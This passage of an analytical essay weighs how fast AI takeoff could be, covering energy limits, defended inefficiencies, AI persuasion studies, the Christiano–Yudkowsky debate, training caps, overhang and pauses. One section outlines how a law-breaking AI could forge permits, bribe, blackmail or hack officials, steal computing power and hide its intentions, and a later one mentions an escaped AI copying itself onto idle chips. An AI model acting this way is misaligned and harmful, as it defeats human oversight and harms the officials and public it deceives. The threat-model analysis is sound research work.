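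Binder's calculation is good evidence that physics doesn't require energy projects to take years, but it doesn't show how soon an AGI could have the energy. He assumes plenty of robot workers, decades' worth of engineering progress, and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. He expects the first doubling of energy production to take about four years if robots and AIs replaced workers but kept using today's methods, because only a small part of industry now makes the equipment for building more industry.

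Cheap energy would also leave other limits in place. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy with current technology, the shortest possible doubling time is about seven months. Making energy free shortens that only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then become the bottleneck. He thinks chips and robots could be even harder to produce quickly. If chips remain the tighter limit on AI, as they were at the end of 2026, doubling the power supply every 16 days would do little to speed up takeoff. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his work shows rapid growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

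AI might raise physical output sooner by directing human workers. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* estimates that this could multiply output by about ten within a few years, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations and two from more people doing manual work. The factor of three is one of the few numerical estimates of the slack in ordinary organisations. The paper presents all these figures as uncertain, and the gain depends on managers letting an AI reorganise their companies.

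### People who gain from the waste

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky gives three reasons why obvious problems persist. The people who could fix them may gain nothing by doing so. Decision-makers may be unable to tell whose information is good. Or a system may be stuck in a bad state that nobody can improve alone, even though everybody would benefit if they all changed together.

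One of his examples is intravenous food for babies who can't digest milk. For years the standard American product used soybean oil, which doctors had linked to liver damage. A fish-oil version was available in Europe, but American hospitals had trouble getting it until regulators approved it in 2018. More intelligence wouldn't have changed the regulators' incentive to delay, because a regulator may lose her job for approving a harmful product, but few people blame her for delaying a good one.

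Yudkowsky also points out that an inefficiency may offer no profit to the person who notices it. If houses in a city are overpriced, a clever investor can refuse to buy one but has no easy way to bet that prices will fall. An AI that knew the right price of every house would have the same difficulty.

Some inefficiencies have active defenders. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $100 each per year and earns 20,000 business owners $300,000 each. Abolishing it would save consumers $10 billion a year and cost the owners $6 billion, a net gain of $4 billion. But few consumers will campaign to save $100, while the owners will hire lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule.

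In his 2025 post *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects obstacles of this kind to matter more as AI improves. Government, health care and education have weak incentives to adopt AI quickly, and they make up a larger share of the economy as other industries become more efficient. He has guessed that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth. By contrast, many models that allow for explosive growth include little politics. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, doesn't yet include rules that might stop AI from replacing lawyers or judges.

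An AI might win over the defenders by paying them. In the example, consumers could give the owners $7 billion a year and still save $3 billion. Such deals are rare because they are hard to organise and because the owners doubt that the payments will continue. AI could help organise them and perhaps reassure the owners.

Competition between countries could also put pressure on the defenders. If one country lets AI reorganise its industry and becomes much richer and better armed, its rivals have a strong reason to follow. The pressure should be strongest for activities that can move. If Texas refuses permission for a data centre, the developer can try another state or country. The pressure is weaker for housing, since San Francisco's homeowners lose little when Tokyo builds more flats. Competition hasn't opened borders to workers either, although the estimated gains are enormous. AI might offer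 larger and more visible advantages than housing or immigration reform, especially to armies, and fear of a rival can overcome objections that money can't. But rivalry also creates new inefficiencies, such as America's restrictions on exporting AI chips to China.

### Changing people's minds

A superintelligence might instead persuade people to accept reform. AI is already better than very good human persuaders in at least one setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each persuader moved these ratings, compared with a chat on a neutral subject.

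| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 payment to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

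Older systems were less impressive. *This House Debates AI* describes a test in which Llama 3.1, released in 2024, won 51.2% of its debates against experienced human debaters. The test measured who won, not how many people changed their views, so it gives only a rough idea of how much AI has improved.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. It sent replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were more persuaded when they read more factual claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

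When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. They also found no detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. This may not matter to an AI that needs to win one vote, but an AI that needs a town to tolerate a data centre for twenty years would have to keep persuading people.

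The experiments also tested people who had little to lose. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and typically spent 14 minutes reading the other side's arguments. A homeowner who fears for the value of her house might not read them at all, and a business owner with $300,000 a year at stake has a strong reason to resist persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading people to give away a few pence is a very weak test of that prediction. People defending an inefficiency can also use AI to argue their case, unless only one side has access to the best system.

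The results make it more plausible that AI could shift opinion on subjects people haven't thought much about, but they provide little evidence that it could win over an organised group that benefits from the present rules. A superintelligence might be far better than current AI at finding the few officials who matter and working out what each of them wants, but nobody has tested anything like this.

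### Waste that protects something

Some inefficiencies are smaller than they look because the apparent waste has a purpose. The American drug regulator that was slow to approve the fish-oil feed also held up thalidomide in 1960 and 1961. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Before anyone knew about the birth defects, her requests must have looked like bureaucratic delay to the company seeking approval.

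Estimates of slack should therefore subtract the value of the protection a rule provides. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion a year and prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once a century on average and cost $600 billion. The protection is worth $6 billion a year, so only $4 billion of the rule's annual cost is waste.

Spare capacity can also look wasteful when it is useful. The grid may need a power plant during a cold week even if the plant runs for only a few days a year. Human review of AI's work may be the only way to know whether the work is any good, even though it looks like a delay worth removing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that once automation is cheap, the cost of human checking becomes the bottleneck to growth.

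AI might provide the same protection for less. If sensors and constant monitoring prevented the accident for $1 billion a year, the country could save $9 billion by replacing the rule, compared with $4 billion by abolishing it. A superintelligence should also be better than people at telling useful rules from useless ones. In these cases the slack is larger than a careful economist would estimate today.

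Local consent is harder to replace, because residents partly value making the decision themselves. An AI could offer them a quieter data centre and lower electricity bills, and they might agree. But if it built the data centre without asking, it would take that decision away from them, even if it had correctly predicted that they would like the result. How much of the need for consent counts as slack depends on how much weight one gives to people's right to refuse.

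### An AI that breaks the law

These obstacles affect an AI that acts within the law differently from one that doesn't.

| Obstacle | AI that obeys the law | AI that breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Slow steps | Must speed them up or redesign the process | The same |
| Building and testing | Must wait, but can hire people and buy equipment openly | Can skip safety tests, but may have to hide its work |
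| Defenders | Must persuade, outbid or outcompete them | Can also bribe, threaten or hack them |
| Rules that protect people | Must follow them or get them changed | Can ignore them and leave others to bear the harm |

The difference between a lawful and an unlawful AI is greatest for defended inefficiencies. Where a lawful AI needs a permit, an unlawful one could forge it or blackmail the official who grants it. It could also choose gains that need no permission, such as stolen computing power, which it could use directly to make itself more capable.

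Breaking the law helps less with large physical projects. Nobody can hide a chip factory or a nuclear reactor for the years it takes to build, and contractors would stop work if the police intervened. Once people realised what was happening, the AI could also lose the suppliers and power companies it depended on. It might avoid this by keeping its intentions secret until it had enough robots to run its own supply chain, but waiting for the robots would delay it.

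Damaging an economy is much easier than running one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may make its dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker who breaks one link, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory, can disrupt the whole chain. An AI might therefore be able to do enormous harm long before it could build a reactor faster than people do.

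## Would removing inefficiencies in advance make takeoff slower or safer?

An AGI can't exploit an inefficiency that is already gone. Weaker AI systems or human reforms might remove much of the world's inefficiency before AGI arrives. Christiano expects weaker AIs to do most of this without anyone planning it.

### Who takes the gains?

In the 2018 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said that nobody will be able to take over every computer by sending a new human-level AI onto the internet, because "much dumber AIs" will already have taken over the computers that were easy to get. He also expected the developers of the first AGI to have little room to be careful, because they will be competing with many systems that are almost as good.

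Christiano made a more hopeful version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that an aligned AI (one that tries to do what its users want) can make the world safer by using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Zoellner used the same phrase two years later. Christiano also doubted that weaker AIs would hide their abilities and leave the gains untouched, because developers keep training their systems to do impressive things, and that training would weed out any system that held back.

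The two versions differ in who gains. If a criminal's AI has already taken over a badly defended computer, an AGI can't simply take it, but its owner is no safer. If an aligned AI has fixed the flaw, the owner and everyone else are better off.

Yudkowsky had already rejected this picture in an online debate about takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), although he did say that regulation would stop weaker systems from taking the gains. He argued that people could double world output by opening borders and building houses, but that this is illegal and would remain so when AIs do the building. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour would save almost no time when approval takes months. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because they have nothing to do with language. He expected these limits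 to hold until an AI was powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy, with world growth staying near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

Besides regulation, another of his reasons was that AI might cross a threshold, as a nuclear reactor does. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average, but keeps growing if each leads to 1.001. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything.

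Yudkowsky once imagined a company using a crude language model on Twitter to persuade voters in a few rich countries to accept open borders and more housing. World output might then double over four years, which would make takeoff slow by Christiano's test. He responded "SO WHAT", because somebody would still build a dangerous AGI afterwards. If he is right, removing inefficiencies early would improve the economic statistics without making anyone safer.

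Christiano replied that he was talking about how much AI speeds up research after allowing for real bottlenecks, and that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers came to dominate the process. He conceded that a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then one day become willing.

The record up to the end of 2026 partly supports each of them. Christiano had predicted that chip-making would expand massively and bid up the price of its inputs, with trillions of dollars of investment and probably trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Chip makers have since expanded enormously and memory prices have soared, although revenue is still far from trillions. Weaker AIs have also found thousands of software flaws, but they have done very little about housing, borders or reactors, much as Yudkowsky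 expected.

Suppose that rules protect 80% of the world's slack and that weaker AIs halve the rest every year. After three years, they have used up seven eighths of the unprotected slack, but 82.5% of the total remains. A lawful AGI would also leave most of this alone, because it would face the same rules. The remaining slack is therefore mainly available to an AGI that can persuade, bribe or threaten the people who guard it.

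Weaker AIs would also need time to remove inefficiencies. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects progress to be gradual and predictable until AI can do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. If so, weaker AIs could spend years on the easy gains before the jump, but systems just above human level would have hardly any time for the harder ones.

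### The valley

If rules protect most of the world's inefficiencies, people could change those rules before AGI arrives. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a 2022 forum post, argues that this might be a mistake. The "valley" is a range in which better policy makes the world more dangerous, because a slightly more rational society gets richer and builds AGI sooner, but only a much more rational one would also handle AGI well.

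The post considers three reforms: admitting more immigrants, especially skilled ones; allowing cheaper and denser housing, especially around San Francisco; and building a lot of nuclear and renewable power. Its argument runs as follows:

- These reforms speed up AI research by bringing clever people together, making experiments cheaper and leaving investors with more money.
- Losing time to solve AI safety does more harm than the reforms do good by speeding up safety research.
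- The risk from AI outweighs everything else.
- So people who worry about AI should not support the reforms, and perhaps should oppose them.

Housing and nuclear power are also on Zoellner's list. He saw them as inefficiencies an AGI could exploit if people left them unreformed, while the post suggests that reforming them would help AI research.

The author finds the conclusion "very distasteful" but considers the objections to it weak, even taken together. AGI may come too soon for any political reform to matter, or so late that decades of stagnation would do more harm than the reforms. Stagnation might also make societies unstable. There may be no valley, if a society wise enough to fix housing is also likely to be wise about AI. Having more clever people in one city might speed up safety research as well as AI research, but this is less plausible for cheap energy, which mainly helps those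 who run enormous experiments.

The objection that the effects are small looks stronger for zoning. Suppose that Duranton and Puga's 8% gain in output arrives evenly over ten years, that spending on AI research rises in proportion, and that, as before, quadrupling this spending doubles the speed of research. An AGI that would otherwise have arrived in ten years would then arrive about ten weeks sooner. Nuclear reactors started today would add little electricity within ten years. Visas for AI researchers could matter much more, because a few thousand people do most of the important work.

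Faster growth could also be safer overall, even if it raises risk for a while. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's work on economic growth and existential risk, explains this with a curve of risk over time. Growth takes the world through the dangerous period more quickly, so the total risk can be lower even though the yearly risk is higher. For example, a risk of 1% a year for 100 years adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe. Doubling the yearly risk but shortening the period to 30 years reduces this to 45%.

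A commenter there doubts that the argument holds for AGI, where the peak risk might be very high. An annual risk of 5% over 30 years adds up to a 79% chance of catastrophe. The commenter also suggests flattening the curve by spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth stays the same, rather than rushing or stagnating.

### Which reforms?

"Pro-growth reform" is too broad a category for this question. A commenter on *The Dial of Progress*, a LessWrong post about treating progress as a single dial, points out that someone can want more progress in general without wanting AGI sooner. The table sorts some reforms by how they would affect AI and the world's defences.

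| Reform | Speeds up AI | Strengthens defences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws in widely used software | Hardly | Yes |
| Faster vaccine production and cleaner indoor air | No | Yes, against engineered diseases |
| Visas for AI researchers | Yes | Yes, if enough of them work on safety |
| Faster permits for data centres | Yes | Only if defenders get the computing power |
| More chip factories | Yes, after a few years | Only if defenders get the chips |
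| Cheaper reactors | Slowly | Slightly |
| Looser zoning | Hardly | Hardly |
| Faster approval of crops such as Golden Rice | No | No |

Fixing software and preventing epidemics are worthwhile whether AGI arrives in three years or thirty. Looser zoning and better crops have so little effect on takeoff that governments should judge them without regard to AI. Delaying better crops to slow AI would leave children at risk of going blind from vitamin A deficiency.

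Reforms that speed up AI but might also strengthen defences are hard to judge. If chips are the bottleneck, as Byrnes suggested, building extra chip factories last would help keep takeoff slow. But more chips would also let people run more of the weaker AIs that find flaws and write fixes. Whether the extra chips would make takeoff safer overall depends on who buys them, and in 2026 most chips went to companies trying to build more capable AI.

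### A cap on training runs

People can also create slack by holding back something that would otherwise grow. Zoellner gave the example of a law capping training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for a decade or longer. He thought such a cap would make it easy for a rule-breaker to build a much more powerful AI than anyone else had.

AI developers have already passed that level. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If training were now capped at 10²⁶ FLOP, anyone who kept a copy of a model trained with more compute than that would have an AI that nobody could legally train again.

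The size of the leap depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve under the cap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach the same performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithms become about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues use is close to the central estimate.

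Progress might be much slower under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements made since 2012 on small models and found most helped very little. Most of the measured gain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use and whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. If improvements help mainly in larger runs, developers barred from larger runs will find fewer of them.

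Suppose a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly today's price, and a rule-breaker has $1 billion to spend on one training run. That money buys 10²⁷ FLOP on the day the cap begins, ten times the legal limit. The table shows the position ten years later. If the cap doesn't slow progress in hardware or algorithms, computing power per dollar doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If the cap slows both, computing power per dollar doubles every five years and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 every year.

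| After ten years | Chips and algorithms keep improving | The cap slows both |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 32 times higher | 4 times higher |
| The rule-breaker's run, compared with the cap | 320 times larger | 40 times larger |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 59,000 times higher | 58 times higher |

Davidson's scale spans a 10,000-fold increase, from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all. Measured in doublings, a training run 320 times larger covers 63% of that distance, and one 40 times larger covers 40%. Zoellner is right that either would be a large lead, but the tenfold increase that $1 billion would buy on the first day already covers 25%. The ten years of waiting add another 38% if chips keep improving at the usual speed, and 15% if they don't.

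Better algorithms don't increase the rule-breaker's lead as long as everybody can use them, but they do let lawful developers build more capable AI. If algorithms become 59,000 times more efficient, AI that can initially do a fifth of cognitive tasks could get past the end of Davidson's scale without anyone breaking the cap. The cap would then have failed to stop AGI, and the rule-breaker would be a minor part of the problem. If the cap does limit algorithmic progress, lawful developers cover only 44% of the distance to the end of the scale in ten years.

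The worst combination is slow progress in algorithms with fast progress in chips, because someone who broke the cap on training could then cross the rest of the scale in a single run. This combination is quite possible, since a cap on training doesn't limit how many copies of existing models people run, and demand for chips might therefore stay high. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. A world that capped training runs but kept making chips would therefore have plenty of machines for an escaped AI to copy itself onto.

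### When would the slack come back?

In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Stein-Perlman concluded that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. Developers must suddenly escape the limit, either by evading it or because a government lifts it, and progress must then largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

A limit could end suddenly if it had a fixed expiry date, if a court struck it down, or if a government feared that a foreign rival was ahead. Evasion also gets easier as chips improve, because a training run needs fewer of them. A chip common in 2024 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. If chips became 32 times faster, about 900 would be enough, and inspectors would have far more buildings to check.

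Stein-Perlman expected developers to catch up only partly after a slowdown, because a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the same team did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Weaker models also bring in revenue, data and new researchers, which help build the next model, and a developer that has stood still for years has less of each. He called the usual claim that slowing AI creates a dangerous overhang "far too strong". It clearly doesn't apply to some ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive.

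He suggested a limit that rises gradually instead of one that ends. In the example above, a cap that doubled every two years would keep pace with falling chip prices. After a decade, the rule-breaker's run would still be ten times the legal limit, not 320 times.

History offers little support for a dramatic catch-up. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external had stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and where progress then quickly returned to the old trend. The nearest he found was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts to break it, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they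 didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. A comment on the LessWrong copy of Heninger's article adds the American navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but the navies of the other great powers show nothing similar.

Heninger also used the example of nuclear power, whose costs fell quickly in the United States in the 1960s before safety rules multiplied. Supporters hope that lighter rules could make reactors ten times cheaper, returning costs to their 1960s level. If the lost progress had been building up as an overhang, they should expect reactors to become about a million times cheaper, but nobody expects that. When regulation holds an industry back, workers, investors and suppliers leave, and the improvements they would have made never happen.

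He gave several reasons why AI might follow the usual pattern. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For instance, when American scientists ended their temporary halt to some genetic engineering experiments in 1975, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also discourages investors and students, and it would slow down chip makers too, because AI developers buy so many of the world's advanced chips.

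Jet engines improved during the war because aircraft needed them, and record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market. AI chips are different because AI is their main use. A cap that still let people run existing models would resemble the jet engine case more than a complete ban would. Heninger's survey is good evidence that catch-up is rare, but no technology in it resembles AI closely enough to settle the question.

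### What a pause does directly

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* starts from the fact that a pause delays AI, which people tend to forget when they argue about overhang. Anyone who thinks overhang makes a pause harmful believes that a side effect outweighs this main effect. That can happen, but the post argues that they should have to show it. Progress needs chips, algorithms, experienced teams and data centres, and a pause reduces demand for nearly all of them. Some of the work missed during a pause also has to happen in a fixed order, so developers couldn't catch up overnight however much they spent.

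An example shows how complete the catch-up would have to be. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in four years and superintelligence two years later, but governments stop all progress for five years, starting now. When the pause ends, AI immediately regains some share of the lost progress and then continues at the normal speed.

| Share of lost progress regained | AGI arrives in year | Superintelligence arrives in year | Length of takeoff |
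|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 | 6 | 2 years |
| All of it | 5 | 6 | 1 year |
| Half | 6.5 | 8.5 | 2 years |
| None | 9 | 11 | 2 years |

Takeoff gets shorter only if AI regains more than 80% of the progress it lost to the pause. Even with complete catch-up, superintelligence arrives no sooner than it would have without a pause. The pause then replaces a year with AGI with a year without it, which counts against pausing if safety researchers learn most from the strongest models, and in its favor if governments need time before AGI exists.

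The example understates the drawbacks of a pause in two ways. First, it ignores how suddenly progress would return. If AI regains half of the lost progress, two and a half years of improvement arrive at once, and people have no time to get used to the systems in between. According to a comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a pause would probably delay powerful AI but leave less time at the critical stage. Second, the example leaves out any chips added during the pause, which would make takeoff faster once AGI existed.

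The length of a pause matters too. If one company stops training for two weeks after an accident, computing power becomes about 1% cheaper in the meantime, which creates far too small an overhang to be a reason for or against stopping. A decade-long cap that ends on a single day could create an overhang large enough to affect the decision.

### Speed and defence

Some objections to pausing AI don't depend on takeoff speed. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI will eventually drive most economic growth, so pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, and people would lose the benefits of everything that depends on it. Somebody can accept that a pause would slow takeoff and still oppose it because they think people would lose too much.

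A slower takeoff is useful mainly because it gives people time to prepare, but they may waste it. A world with secure computers, good vaccines and well-tested AI might get through a two-year takeoff more safely than an unprepared world would get through a five-year one. Zoellner ended up with a similar view, which he described as closest to "d/acc".

The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed accelerating some technologies more than others. The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argued that people live more freely where defence is easier than attack. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped it stay independent without a powerful ruler. His examples of technology that can have a similar effect include better ventilation against airborne diseases, software mathematically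 proven to lack certain flaws, and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.

These technologies reduce the slack that an AGI could turn into power over people, and hardly any of them would bring AGI sooner. They are also useful against ordinary criminals and diseases, so money spent on them wouldn't be wasted if AGI takes much longer than expected. And they don't require people to give up housing and cheap energy for a small delay, which is the problem with the valley argument.

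However, defensive technologies are often hard to tell from offensive ones. The AI that found more than ten thousand software flaws for Anthropic could have found them for an attacker. The work was defensive because the companies responsible for the software heard about the flaws first and had a chance to fix them. Better defences may also do little against a superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

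Buterin accepted part of this in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He wrote that if superintelligence might arrive within a few years, defensive technology may not be ready in time, so he also wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. That would give more time to prepare defences, but it would leave an enormous number of chips idle. Switching them all back on at once would raise computing power by a factor of 10 to 100, a quarter to a half of the distance on Davidson's scale. Governments could avoid much of that jump by switching the chips back on gradually.
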